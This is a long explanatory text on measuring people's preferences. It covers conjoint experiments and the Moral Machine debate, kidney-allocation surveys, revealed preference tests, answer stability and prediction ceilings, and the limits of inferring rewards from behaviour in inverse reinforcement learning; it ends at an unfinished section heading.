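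The average can also hide disagreement. Suppose a railway company asks 100 travellers to choose between journeys that differ in price, length and whether the carriage bans phone calls. The ban makes 80 of them 5 percentage points more likely to choose a journey. The other 20 have to make calls for work, and the ban makes them 20 points less likely to choose it. The average effect is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, the same as if nobody cared about the ban. If the ban made the second group 40 points less likely instead, the average would be −4 points, even though four travellers in five like the ban.

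Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, make this objection to studies of elections, which often present average effects as what most voters want, although the average can point in the opposite direction to the majority's preference. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) reply that it is useful to combine the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. An earlier summary of that argument, *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections*, equates the average effect with the change in a candidate's expected share of the vote. Each side is right about a different question. The railway would lose bookings by banning calls, so its sales department needs the −4 points, but a report that "travellers oppose the ban" would be false.

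To find such divisions, researchers can estimate effects for each group separately. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment on immigration in which the average effects differed little between countries of origin, but more ethnocentric respondents seemed to favour some countries over others. Researchers may not know beforehand which groups to compare. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) sorts respondents into clusters by their patterns of choice and finds a clear penalty for immigrants from Iraq in one cluster.

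Comparing groups adds a complication, because an average effect is always relative to a reference level. With three or more levels, changing the reference can change which groups seem to differ. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) therefore mainly reports *marginal means* from an experiment in which 14,239 people each compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. A marginal mean is the share of options with a given feature that respondents choose, so it needs no reference level.

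### The Moral Machine

The largest experiment of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website launched in June 2016. It asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it has to kill one of two groups. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

The dilemmas came in sessions of 13. One was entirely random, and two focused on each of six differences between the groups: age, gender, fitness, social status, number, and humans versus pets. The website also varied three other factors, for nine in all: whether the car had to swerve, whether one group was inside the car, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

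The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than for old ones. Since sparing one group meant killing the other, respondents chose the younger group roughly three times in four. The preferences for sparing women over men and pedestrians over passengers were weak.

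Awad and colleagues drew claims about values from these averages. They suggested that the three strongest preferences could be building blocks for machine ethics, or at least topics for policymakers to consider. They contrasted the preference for the young with the 2017 rules of a German ethics commission, which rejected any distinction by age. They predicted a strong backlash when a self-driving car sacrifices children, but did not argue that governments must follow public opinion.

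"The Moral Machine experiment" also grouped 130 countries into three clusters by their average choices. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" one, which includes Latin America. Among the 492,921 users who completed a survey about themselves, no split by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion reversed any preference. These are averages within groups, so every group could still contain a minority with the opposite view. A single session contains only two dilemmas focused on age, too few to estimate how much weight one person gives to age.

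With so many decisions, random sampling error is negligible, but their number does not correct for bias in who took part. Visitors chose to come to the website, and Awad and colleagues caution that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They point out that countries culturally closer to the United States made choices closer to American ones (a correlation of 0.49), which suggests that the answers were not arbitrary. The experiment also did not use the fully randomised design that conjoint analysis requires, as *ConjointNet* (2025) notes.

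### The forced-choice objection

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that the car should ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this mattered by asking 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. One group had to choose, for example, between saving men and saving women. The other group could also answer that the car should treat both equally.

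When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Even a very slight preference for saving women would produce the 87.7% figure if most people shared it and had no other basis for choosing. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives.

In a published reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two answers contained the word "kill" and the third did not, although it could just as accurately have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In their second study, the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. According to the reply, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the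 questions. It remained high for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The reply also argues that visitors who thought age should not matter could have decided by the other features, and that if enough of them had done so, the average effect of age would have been close to zero. This is true of visitors who care about other features that differ between the groups. But a visitor who believes in equal treatment and leans slightly towards the young may follow that leaning when one group has to die, without wanting it programmed into a car.

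Finally, Awad and colleagues presented previously unpublished answers from sliders that users could move after a session. There was one slider for each factor, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. For gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers versus pedestrians, the most common answer was equal treatment. Social status was the exception, because users had tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equal treatment on the slider.

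These answers are the best evidence in the reply, because users could choose equality without any wording about killing. But each slider started at an estimate based on the user's own forced choices, which may have pulled the answers towards that estimate. Awad and colleagues partly address this by looking only at sliders that users had moved, and they find similar results.

The two sides agree that people want to save more lives and do not want cars to favour the rich. They disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's first sample chose equal treatment, while the slider answers favoured the young. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 89.9% preferred a car that ignored personal features to one that used age, gender and status together. This doesn't settle the disagreement, because participants may have been rejecting only some of those features. The safest reading of the Moral Machine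 is that most visitors would save the young if they had to choose, but they may not want a rule that does so.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) show why more forced choices might not reveal whether someone values equal treatment, which is a property of a whole rule rather than of one crash. Suppose one person wants cars to spare men and women equally often, and another doesn't care about gender. In any single crash, both may pick at random, so both get a weight of zero on gender. Only the first would object to a car that always spared women. Flanigan and Si prove that some preferences of this kind cannot be detected from separate comparisons, however many there are. They propose asking people directly which priorities a rule should respect, and using those answers to interpret the choices.

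The problem also affects later work that reuses the data. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry weights to each country's Moral Machine choices and treats the countries as voters on policy. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how close their average effects are to the human ones. A model that matched those averages would match what people chose when they had no option for equal treatment.

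### What to check before relying on the weights

The options offered to respondents are worth checking first, because they can affect the results. In a small study by McElfresh and colleagues, 60 people had to choose between two kidney patients in each of 15 pairs, and another 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The forced group gave 83% of its votes to the more popular patient. In the other group, that patient got 89% of the votes when coin flips were excluded, and 77% when each flip counted as half a vote for each patient. Neither calculation reproduces the forced result, so a researcher can't work out from forced choices how people would have answered if they could abstain. Offering the coin-flip option to a random half of respondents would show how much the results depend on it.

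Adding an ordinary option can also make a logit model's predictions wrong. Suppose Anna is equally likely to take the train or a flight, and a second airline starts selling an identical flight. The model then gives each of the three options a one-third chance, but Anna would probably still take the train half the time and split the other half between the airlines. The error comes from the model's assumption that a new option never changes the relative odds of the old ones.

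Order can distort the weights if some respondents favour whatever they see first. An advantage of 0.2 points for the patient on the left would lead people to choose that patient 55% of the time even when the two were identical. If the patient who would gain more years were always on the left, this habit would inflate the weight on years gained. Freedman and colleagues reversed the positions for half of their participants, and Boerstler and colleagues also shuffled the order of the features. Researchers can then add a weight for position to the model and test whether it differs from zero.

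Omitted features are harder to detect, because respondents may guess their values. Suppose a survey gives years gained and years waited but not age, and respondents assume that patients are two years younger for each extra year they would gain. If respondents' true weights are 0.06 per year gained and 0.02 per year younger, the fitted weight on years gained will be 0.06 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.10. With a weight of 0.20 per year waited, one year of waiting then seems to be worth two years gained. Between patients whom respondents know to be the same age, it would be worth 0.20 / 0.06, or more than three.

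To reduce this risk, researchers can ask people what matters before choosing the features. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name characteristics that a kidney policy ought and ought not to consider, and 80 of the answers about what it ought to consider mentioned age. Researchers can also ask respondents afterwards what else they would have wanted to know. In the interviews by Keswani and colleagues, 6 of the 20 participants lacked confidence in their judgments, and some of them said more information about the patients might change their decision.

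## Checking that the choices are consistent enough to interpret

A computer can fit weights to any set of choices, even random ones. Before interpreting the weights as a person's values, a researcher should check that the person's choices are consistent with one another and that the person would make them again.

### Choices that contradict each other

Samuelson proposed that a purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over the others the buyer could have afforded. If so, two purchases can contradict each other. Suppose a researcher gives Anna 10 tokens to spend on euros for herself and euros for a charity, then changes the prices and gives her another 10 tokens.

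| | Price of €1 for Anna | Price of €1 for the charity | Anna picks | Cost of her pick | Cost of her pick from the other round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2 tokens | 1 token | €4 for herself, €2 for the charity | 10 | 8 |
| Round 2 | 1 token | 2 tokens | €2 for herself, €4 for the charity | 10 | 8 |

In round 1, Anna could have bought €2 for herself and €4 for the charity for 8 tokens, with 2 tokens left. She chose €4 for herself and €2 for the charity instead, so she seems to prefer that split. In round 2, she could have bought that same split with 2 tokens left, but she turned it down. If she always prefers more money for herself and more for the charity, no fixed ranking fits both choices.

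Contradictions can also run through a chain. Someone might choose A when B was affordable, B when C was affordable, and C when A was affordable. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) covers chains of any length. Choices break the axiom if such a chain leads back to its starting point and at least one rejected bundle in it was strictly cheaper than the chosen one (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024, *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*). If every rejected bundle cost the same as the one chosen over it, the person may like them all equally, which the axiom allows.

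### What consistent choices establish

In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a person's purchases satisfy this axiom, there is a *utility function* that explains all of them. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If the purchases break the axiom, no utility function that rises with the amount of each good can explain them. Without the condition that more is better, indifference between all bundles could explain any set of purchases.

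The theorem also provides a calculation. The researcher looks for a number *u* for each chosen bundle and a positive number λ for each round, such that for every two rounds *s* and *t*:

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, both at the prices of round t)

For Anna, this gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. No such numbers exist, because each bundle would have to be worth less than the other.

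Now suppose Anna had bought €2 for herself and €6 for the charity in round 1, and €6 and €2 in round 2. Each bundle cost 10 tokens and would have cost 14 in the other round, so she never chose one when she could have bought the other. Afriat's method then gives a utility function equal to the total amount of money plus the smaller of the two shares. But her choices also fit a different function, a^0.37 + b^0.37, where *a* is Anna's money and *b* the charity's. If €1 for Anna cost 3 tokens and €1 for the charity cost 1, she would give the charity everything under the first function but keep about €1.15 under the second. Her choices pass the test, so a stable ranking could explain them, but many different rankings may do so.

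### Measuring the size of a contradiction

A single mistake is enough to violate the axiom, so researchers also measure how serious the contradictions are. Dziewulski and colleagues describe the most common measure, Afriat's *efficiency index*. The researcher counts a chosen bundle as preferred only to bundles that cost less than a fraction of its price, and lowers that fraction until the contradictions disappear.

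Anna's original bundles cost 10 tokens each, and the ones she rejected cost 8. At a fraction of 0.9, the cut-off is 9 tokens and the contradiction remains. At 0.8, the cut-off is 8 tokens and the rejected bundles no longer fall below it, so the contradiction disappears and her efficiency index is 0.8. If she has a stable ranking, she may be wasting up to a fifth of her tokens, perhaps by mistake. The index depends on the worst contradiction, so one bad mistake in fifty choices can lower it as much as constant inconsistency.

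### A test of giving

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, ran this test on 176 economics students. Each student divided tokens with an anonymous fellow student in 8 problems, or 11 in the last of five sessions. The value of a token depended on who got it. In one problem, the student had 60 tokens, worth 1 point each if kept and 2 points each if passed on. Each point was worth 10 cents, and the experimenters paid out one problem drawn at random, so any choice could affect what the students earned.

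Eighteen students broke at least one of the revealed preference axioms. For 14 of them, a tiny change in their choices would have removed the contradiction. Only three had an efficiency index below 0.95, the threshold Andreoni and Miller adopted, although they note there is no natural cut-off.

The students had very different preferences. Forty kept everything, 25 always equalised the two payments, and 11 gave the tokens to whichever person would get more points for them. The other 100 fell in between. A perfectly selfish student can pass this test as easily as a generous one, because it checks only whether the student's choices are consistent.

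Andreoni and Miller also checked the assumption that everyone wants more money for both themselves and the other person. The 34 students in the last session saw fixed divisions of points, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for the other student, and chose how many cents each point would be worth, from 0 to 10. Eight chose less than 10 at least once, which reduced both their own payment and the other student's. A researcher who relied on the assumption would have misread these eight students' choices.

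### When passing proves little

Passing a test that almost nobody could fail is weak evidence of consistency. The *power* of a revealed preference test is the chance that it detects someone whose choices don't come from a stable ranking. Researchers usually estimate it by simulating people who choose at random.

Anna's two-round test has little power. Her two budgets cross where each side gets €3.33, and she contradicts herself only if she keeps more than €3.33 in round 1 and gives more than €3.33 in round 2. The most she can keep in round 1 or give in round 2 is €5, so a random chooser would exceed €3.33 a third of the time in each round and a ninth of the time in both, which means eight in nine random choosers would pass.

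Some designs have no power to detect inconsistent choices. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, point out that if the budgets never cross, no choices can contradict each other. This happens when a researcher gives people more tokens at the same prices. Budgets that cross far from where people choose are nearly as uninformative.

Andreoni and Miller's design was much stronger. In their simulations, 78% of random choosers broke the axioms with 8 problems and 95% with 11. At the 8-problem rate, about 111 of the 142 students in the first four sessions would have broken the axioms by choosing at random, but only 13 did. Andreoni and Miller also created artificial students by combining choices from different real ones, and 76% of these broke the axioms with 8 problems. The consistency therefore came from individual students sticking to their own preferences.

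A lenient pass mark further reduces the test's power to detect random choice. When Andreoni and colleagues later simulated the same experiment, 75% of random choosers broke GARP, but only 59% had an efficiency index below 0.95. The 2% of real students below that mark should therefore be compared with the 59%.

A person can pass even a powerful test by following a thoughtless habit. A student who always kept half the tokens, whatever they were worth, would never break GARP. Consistency in one kind of choice also doesn't guarantee consistency in another. Andreoni and colleagues report an experiment in which people traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it, and 44% of them broke GARP.

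### Asking the same question again

Choices between kidney patients don't involve prices, but researchers can still test consistency by showing the same pair again and seeing whether the answer changes. Boerstler and colleagues repeated pairs in both of their kidney studies, which recruited 30 and 82 people. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session included the same six pairs, shown once in the smaller study and twice in the larger, with the patients' positions and the order of features shuffled. They analysed the 19 and 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

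They define a person's *stability* on a pair as the share of the time that the person chose their more frequent choice. Someone who chose the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. The results for the larger study were:

| Repeated pair | Share of answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
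| Controversial pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the smaller study, only one pair really divided participants, and the average stability on it was 89.7%. Boerstler and colleagues report that participants changed their answers to controversial pairs around 10–18% of the time overall, though the averages for these four pairs range from about 10% to 14%.

These figures overstate how stable people's choices are. Someone who tossed a coin each time for a pair shown 20 times would still average about 59% stability, because one patient would usually be chosen more often by chance. Participants also varied widely around the averages. Only 5 of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six pairs, while some split their answers to a controversial pair evenly.

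Participants were almost evenly divided on the second controversial pair, yet most individuals usually gave the same answer each time they were asked. An even split in a survey can therefore come from firm disagreement between people, and researchers can distinguish that from widespread wavering only by repeating the question.

### Why answers changed

Stability was most clearly linked to how close the choice was. On the controversial pairs, it had a correlation of 0.43 with the gap between the two patients' fitted scores. Having more features to compare did not seem to matter much, since participants were 99% stable on one easy pair that, like the controversial pairs, differed in all five features.

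Haste did not explain the changed answers either. On the second controversial pair, answers that went against a person's usual choice took an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the rest. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so they rarely noticed a slip. The longer times are consistent with people hesitating over close decisions, but Boerstler and colleagues did not vary the difficulty or the time allowed, so they could not establish what caused the changes.

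They also tested whether people's way of deciding changed between sessions. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and used it to predict the answer to every possible pair. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs. Models fitted to simulated answers from a fixed rule agreed on 88.6%, so about 11 points of the disagreement would arise even if people never changed how they decided, because 60 answers per session are too few to identify a rule exactly.

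Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining 9-point gap as evidence that people changed their way of deciding. But their simulated person never makes a random error. Someone with constant weights who answered close decisions inconsistently would also produce models that disagree more. Simulating that person would be a better comparison.

They were also surprised that models of different people agreed almost as often, on 73.4% of pairs. However, they fitted those models to all of each person's sessions, and fitted the models that compared a person with themselves to one session at a time. More data makes a model more reliable, so people probably agree with themselves more, relative to others, than these figures suggest.

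*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence of change, from a larger sample of 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time. Models fitted to two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the correlation was only −0.12. Random wavering at a constant rate would reduce agreement equally however long the gap, so this is some evidence that people's ways of deciding changed over time.

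### What a changed answer means

Counting changed answers does not reveal why they changed. Suppose two people see the same pair ten times.

| Answers in order | Stability |
|---|---|
| A B A A B A B A B A | 60% |
| A A A A A A B B B B | 60% |

A person who goes back and forth between answers may be indifferent, making random errors, or without a settled preference, while a person who switches once is more likely to have changed their mind. Researchers should therefore look at the order of the answers as well as the stability score.

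A lasting change can still be hard to interpret. Keswani and colleagues found that their steadier participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. These participants may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers the better guide, or they may have become tired and stopped reading everything, which would favour the earlier answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

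A person who thinks two patients have equal claims can pick either without being inconsistent. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients care which of them is picked. A system that learned from this person's answers might treat an arbitrary pick as a reason to favour one patient over the other.

### What to do about unstable answers

The simplest remedy is to repeat the questions, especially the difficult ones. If someone favours patient A and says so 80% of the time, a single answer misstates their leaning one time in five. The majority of three answers is right 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. This works only if the errors are independent and the leaning stays the same, so it won't help when someone has changed their mind. It is better to repeat the questions on different days, because a passing mood could affect all the answers in one session.

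The difficult pairs show the most about how a person trades one feature against another, because almost any sensible set of weights predicts the answers to the easy ones. Dropping the difficult pairs would make the data look cleaner but would lose much of that information.

Researchers can also let people say that they are undecided. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024), which appears to use data from the same survey as Boerstler and colleagues, describes a "Flip a coin" button that existed only as a prototype. Participants with no preference therefore had to pick someone, which may account for some of the changed answers. Separate options for "either would be fine" and "I can't decide" would be more useful than a single option, because only the first expresses a settled view. A person who often says they can't decide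 may need more information or more time before researchers fit weights to their answers.

Adding a measure of stability to the model does not replace these steps. When Sheraz and colleagues added one, accuracy rose by at most 0.2 percentage points, and with some methods it fell.

### The ceiling on prediction

Instability limits how accurately any model can predict a person's answers. If Anna chooses patient A 86% of the times she sees a certain pair, the best strategy is to predict A every time, which will be right 86% of the time. Suppose 80% of the pairs in a survey are easy, with 99% stability, and 20% are controversial, with 86% stability. The highest possible accuracy is then 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 86%, or about 96%.

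A model that predicts 89% of these answers should be compared with 96% rather than 100%. It should also be compared with guessing. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes a measure that does both, called *completeness*, which is the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (error of a simple guess − error of the model) / (error of a simple guess − lowest possible error)

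If guessing is wrong 50% of the time, the model 11% and the best possible forecast 4%, completeness is 39 / 46, or 85%.

Researchers who can't repeat a question many times often ask it twice and use the agreement between the two answers as a benchmark. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, did this with 1,052 American adults, who gave the same answers to a social survey 79.5% of the time after two weeks. A language model given each person's interview and other survey answers predicted 72.8% of their answers, while always choosing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. The model therefore covered 13.5 of the 20.2 points between that simple guess and people's own consistency, or 67%. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a higher figure, 92%, because it includes the accuracy that the simple guess also achieves.

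The same caution applies to *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for simulating individual people. Its participants' two sets of answers matched with an average accuracy of 81.7%. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the basic simulations reached 71.7%, or about 88% of that benchmark. This ratio also includes the accuracy that a simple guess would achieve.

Agreement between two answers is also lower than the true ceiling. If Anna chooses patient A 86% of the time, two of her answers match with a probability of 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%, while a forecast of A is right 86% of the time. For questions with two options, an agreement rate of *c* implies a ceiling of at most

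½ × (1 + √(2c − 1))

provided that *c* is at least 0.5 and the two answers are independent. Participants who remember their first answer and repeat it will make the ceiling look too high.

The ceiling measured in one session may not hold for the next. Keswani and colleagues grouped their participants by how stable their answers and their fitted models were. Models fitted to each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. When the researchers fitted a model to one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group increased over time in three of four comparisons. A researcher who plans to use someone's weights months later should therefore repeat some of the questions then, and report the accuracy and the ceiling for the new answers.

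## Separating preferences from beliefs and mistakes

A researcher can be unsure what a person wants even when the person's answers are consistent, because every choice depends on the person's beliefs, available options and mistakes as well as their preferences.

### Three workers in a quarry

Suppose a quarry pays €100 a year more than a safe job, and working there raises a person's chance of dying that year by 1 in 10,000. Among 10,000 such workers, we would expect one extra death a year, and together they would receive €1 million in extra pay. An economist who sees someone take the job might conclude that this worker needs at most €1 million per expected death to accept the risk. That conclusion is correct for only one of the following three workers.

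| Worker | Risk the worker believes in | Best alternative | Extra pay the worker would want for the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 1 in 10,000 | Safe job at €100 less | €50 |
| Farid | 1 in 100,000 | Safe job at €100 less | €500 |
| Greta | 1 in 10,000 | Unemployment | €500 |

Eva doesn't mind the risk much. Farid does, but he thinks it is a tenth of its true size, so €50 would seem enough compensation to him. Greta minds the risk as much as Farid does and knows how large it is, but no other employer will hire her. All three would take the job again next year, so we can't distinguish their reasons by testing whether their choices are consistent.

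The difference matters if a government uses the wage to decide how much to spend on safety. Barriers that cost €3 million per death prevented would look too expensive at €1 million per death, although Farid and Greta would value each prevented death at €5 million.

*Private and Public Preferences* gives a political example. Someone who joins a riot against the government evidently prefers rioting to staying out of it. But they may have joined only because they thought staying out was dangerous, and not because they want a change of government.

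### Sen's criticism and a defence

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought economists expected too much of a single preference ranking. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he lists four things this ranking is supposed to do: reflect a person's interests, represent their welfare, summarise their idea of what should be done, and describe what they actually choose.

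When people act on principle, they can choose something that doesn't make them better off. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, your concern is sympathy. If it makes you feel no worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, your concern is commitment. Anna could be booking trains for either reason. If the thought of aircraft emissions would spoil her trip, the train makes her better off. If she would enjoy the flight but thinks flying is wrong, she may book the same train even though it leaves her somewhat worse off.

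Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, also argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or norms. For example, a guest might always pick the second-largest slice of cake out of politeness. Offered a small and a medium slice, the guest takes the small one. When the host adds a large slice, the guest takes the medium one. The guest's preference between the small and medium slices seems to have reversed, but the guest has followed the same rule both times.

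A common reply is that the options need a fuller description. Taking the medium slice when it is the largest on the plate is a different act from taking it when a larger one is there, so the guest's choices don't conflict. But it is hard to decide which differences should count. If they all do, no one ever faces the same options twice, so no one can be inconsistent.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, offers a way to decide what the description of an option should include. Thoma accepts that economists need to know what people believe about their options, but argues that a preference can still be just a pattern in people's choices. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, sets out Thoma's two conditions. The description should fit the person's beliefs about the option, and it should include a feature whenever believing the option has it or lacks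 it would change what the person chooses. Farid's option would then be described as "a job with a 1 in 100,000 risk", and his choice would no longer suggest that he hardly minds dying.

Beck objects that the features that change a person's choices are the ones the person cares about, so Thoma has reintroduced preferences under another name. This objection only partly succeeds, because an economist can find out by experiment which features change people's choices without knowing why. But Beck is right that a pattern may not extend to new circumstances. In an example from Thoma that Beck develops, someone drinks coffee on ordinary days and tea before important meetings, to stay calm. An economist who had seen only ordinary days could explain every choice with a preference for coffee, and would then wrongly predict coffee before the next important meeting.

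The dispute is unsettled. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, like electrons. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable". Thoma and Beck agree on the need to know what workers believe, and that agreement matters more for the researcher at the quarry than the dispute does.

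### Learning rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a machine to learn its aims by watching people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and the machine learns to earn a high total score. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine observes someone's behaviour and estimates the reward function behind it. This is harder than copying the behaviour, but a machine that has learned the aim can also act on it in new situations, or outperform the person it learned from.

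Most methods need an assumption about how people turn their aims into actions. A common one is that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they usually choose the better action and make random errors, more often when the actions are close in value. The probability of choosing action *a* is

P(a) = e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b))

Q(a) is the total reward the person can expect after taking action *a*, and the sum runs over all the available actions *b*. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. With two actions, the equation is the logit formula from choice models. If one action is worth 1 point more than the other, the person chooses the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when β is 1, and 99% when β is 5.

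This assumption works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose Ben wants to be in bed by eleven but stays up watching television on 88 evenings out of 100, and regrets it each time. With β set at 1, the formula implies that staying up is worth ln(88/12), or about 2 points, more to him than going to bed. Another year of similar evenings would strengthen the evidence for this wrong conclusion under the model.

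Researchers can model a particular weakness, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, and estimate its strength together with a person's preferences. But they have to know which weaknesses to include.

### Why simplicity does not identify the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine cannot work out both a person's preferences and their weaknesses from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour and so includes all the person's skills and biases. Very different pairs of reward function and planner can produce the same behaviour. If Ben stayed up every night, at least three pairs would fit.

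| What Ben wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|
| Late nights | He always does what he wants most |
| Early nights | He always does what he wants least |
| Neither | He stays up out of habit, whatever he wants |

The first two rows pair a reward function R with a rational planner and −R with an anti-rational one. The formula for noisy choice has the same ambiguity, because reversing the signs of both β and Q leaves every probability unchanged. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the reward, as in the last row.

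More observations would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume a complete record of what the person would do in every situation. They contrast this with two milder problems. Multiplying all of a rational person's rewards by ten changes neither their choices nor their ranking of the options, so not knowing the scale is harmless. And if Anna's choices don't show whether she likes the train or only the station café, a machine can observe her where there is a train but no café. They cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that observing a perfectly rational agent across a full range of environments removes this second kind of doubt, but the result does not apply to someone whose rationality is in question.

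The machine might still select the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and reward function. The following lengths are invented to illustrate the argument.

| Description | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Ben's behaviour, with no explanation | 10,000 |
| A habit, with no reward | 10,050 |
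| A perfect planner and a reward for doing exactly what Ben does | 10,050 |
| Realistic wants and realistic biases | 12,000 |
| The same wants and biases with both signs reversed | 12,010 |

Any explanation has to generate Ben's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The habit explanation is that description plus a few instructions, so it is close to the minimum length. The explanation that Ben wants to do exactly what he does is also close to the minimum. Reversing both signs in any explanation adds only a few instructions.

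The realistic explanation is longer because it must also specify which of Ben's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the buyers' choices would need to include the size of each effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, which suggests that mistakes can't be identified from behaviour alone.

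### How far the result reaches

Armstrong and Mindermann give proofs about the other explanations, but only informal arguments that the realistic one is longer, a claim they call a conjecture. They also acknowledge that lengths depend on the programming language, and that the true explanation could be the shortest in a specially designed language. Their proofs apply to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

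The conclusion doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the realistic explanation were as short as the habit explanation, simplicity would only produce a tie, and the version with reversed signs would still be about as short. Under the usual rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a 10-bit difference would favour one version by about 1,000 to 1. But changing the programming language could reverse a difference that small, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether Ben wants to sleep.

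Another reply is that people infer each other's wants all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that people cannot have learned them from observation alone. On this view, a machine can infer preferences as people do only if its designers supply some of these assumptions.

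If we ask Ben what he wants, his answer is also behaviour. A planner that always produces the opposite of what he wants could make him misstate his wishes too. His answer helps only if we assume that people usually try to say what they mean. This assumption is reasonable, but we can't derive it from Ben's behaviour without making another one.

Some researchers propose treating apparent mistakes as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power, which would narrow the range of possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

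The anti-rational Ben is easy to rule out if we assume that people get what they want more often than they would by chance. But someone who generally gets what he wants may still stay up too late, so this assumption doesn't resolve the harder cases. The practical risk is therefore that a machine will misclassify particular weaknesses as preferences, rather than infer the opposite of all a person's values.

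### Changing the situation

Researchers can tell some explanations apart by observing people in several situations, if they assume that people respond sensibly to change. Two changes would distinguish the three quarry workers.

| Worker | The quarry posts the true risk | Another employer offers everyone a safe job at €100 less |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | Stays | Stays |
| Farid | Leaves | Stays |
| Greta | Stays | Leaves |

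Farid leaves when he learns about the risk, and Greta leaves when she has another job to go to. Eva stays both times, but someone who stays in a job out of habit would do the same, so the test does not prove that she is content with the risk.

The method also takes time. A researcher may wait years for a new employer to open, and by then a worker may have had children and become more afraid of dying. Large changes in pay or risk would make the test quicker and clearer, but a researcher can't ethically make a job more dangerous to see who leaves.

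### Letting people review their choices

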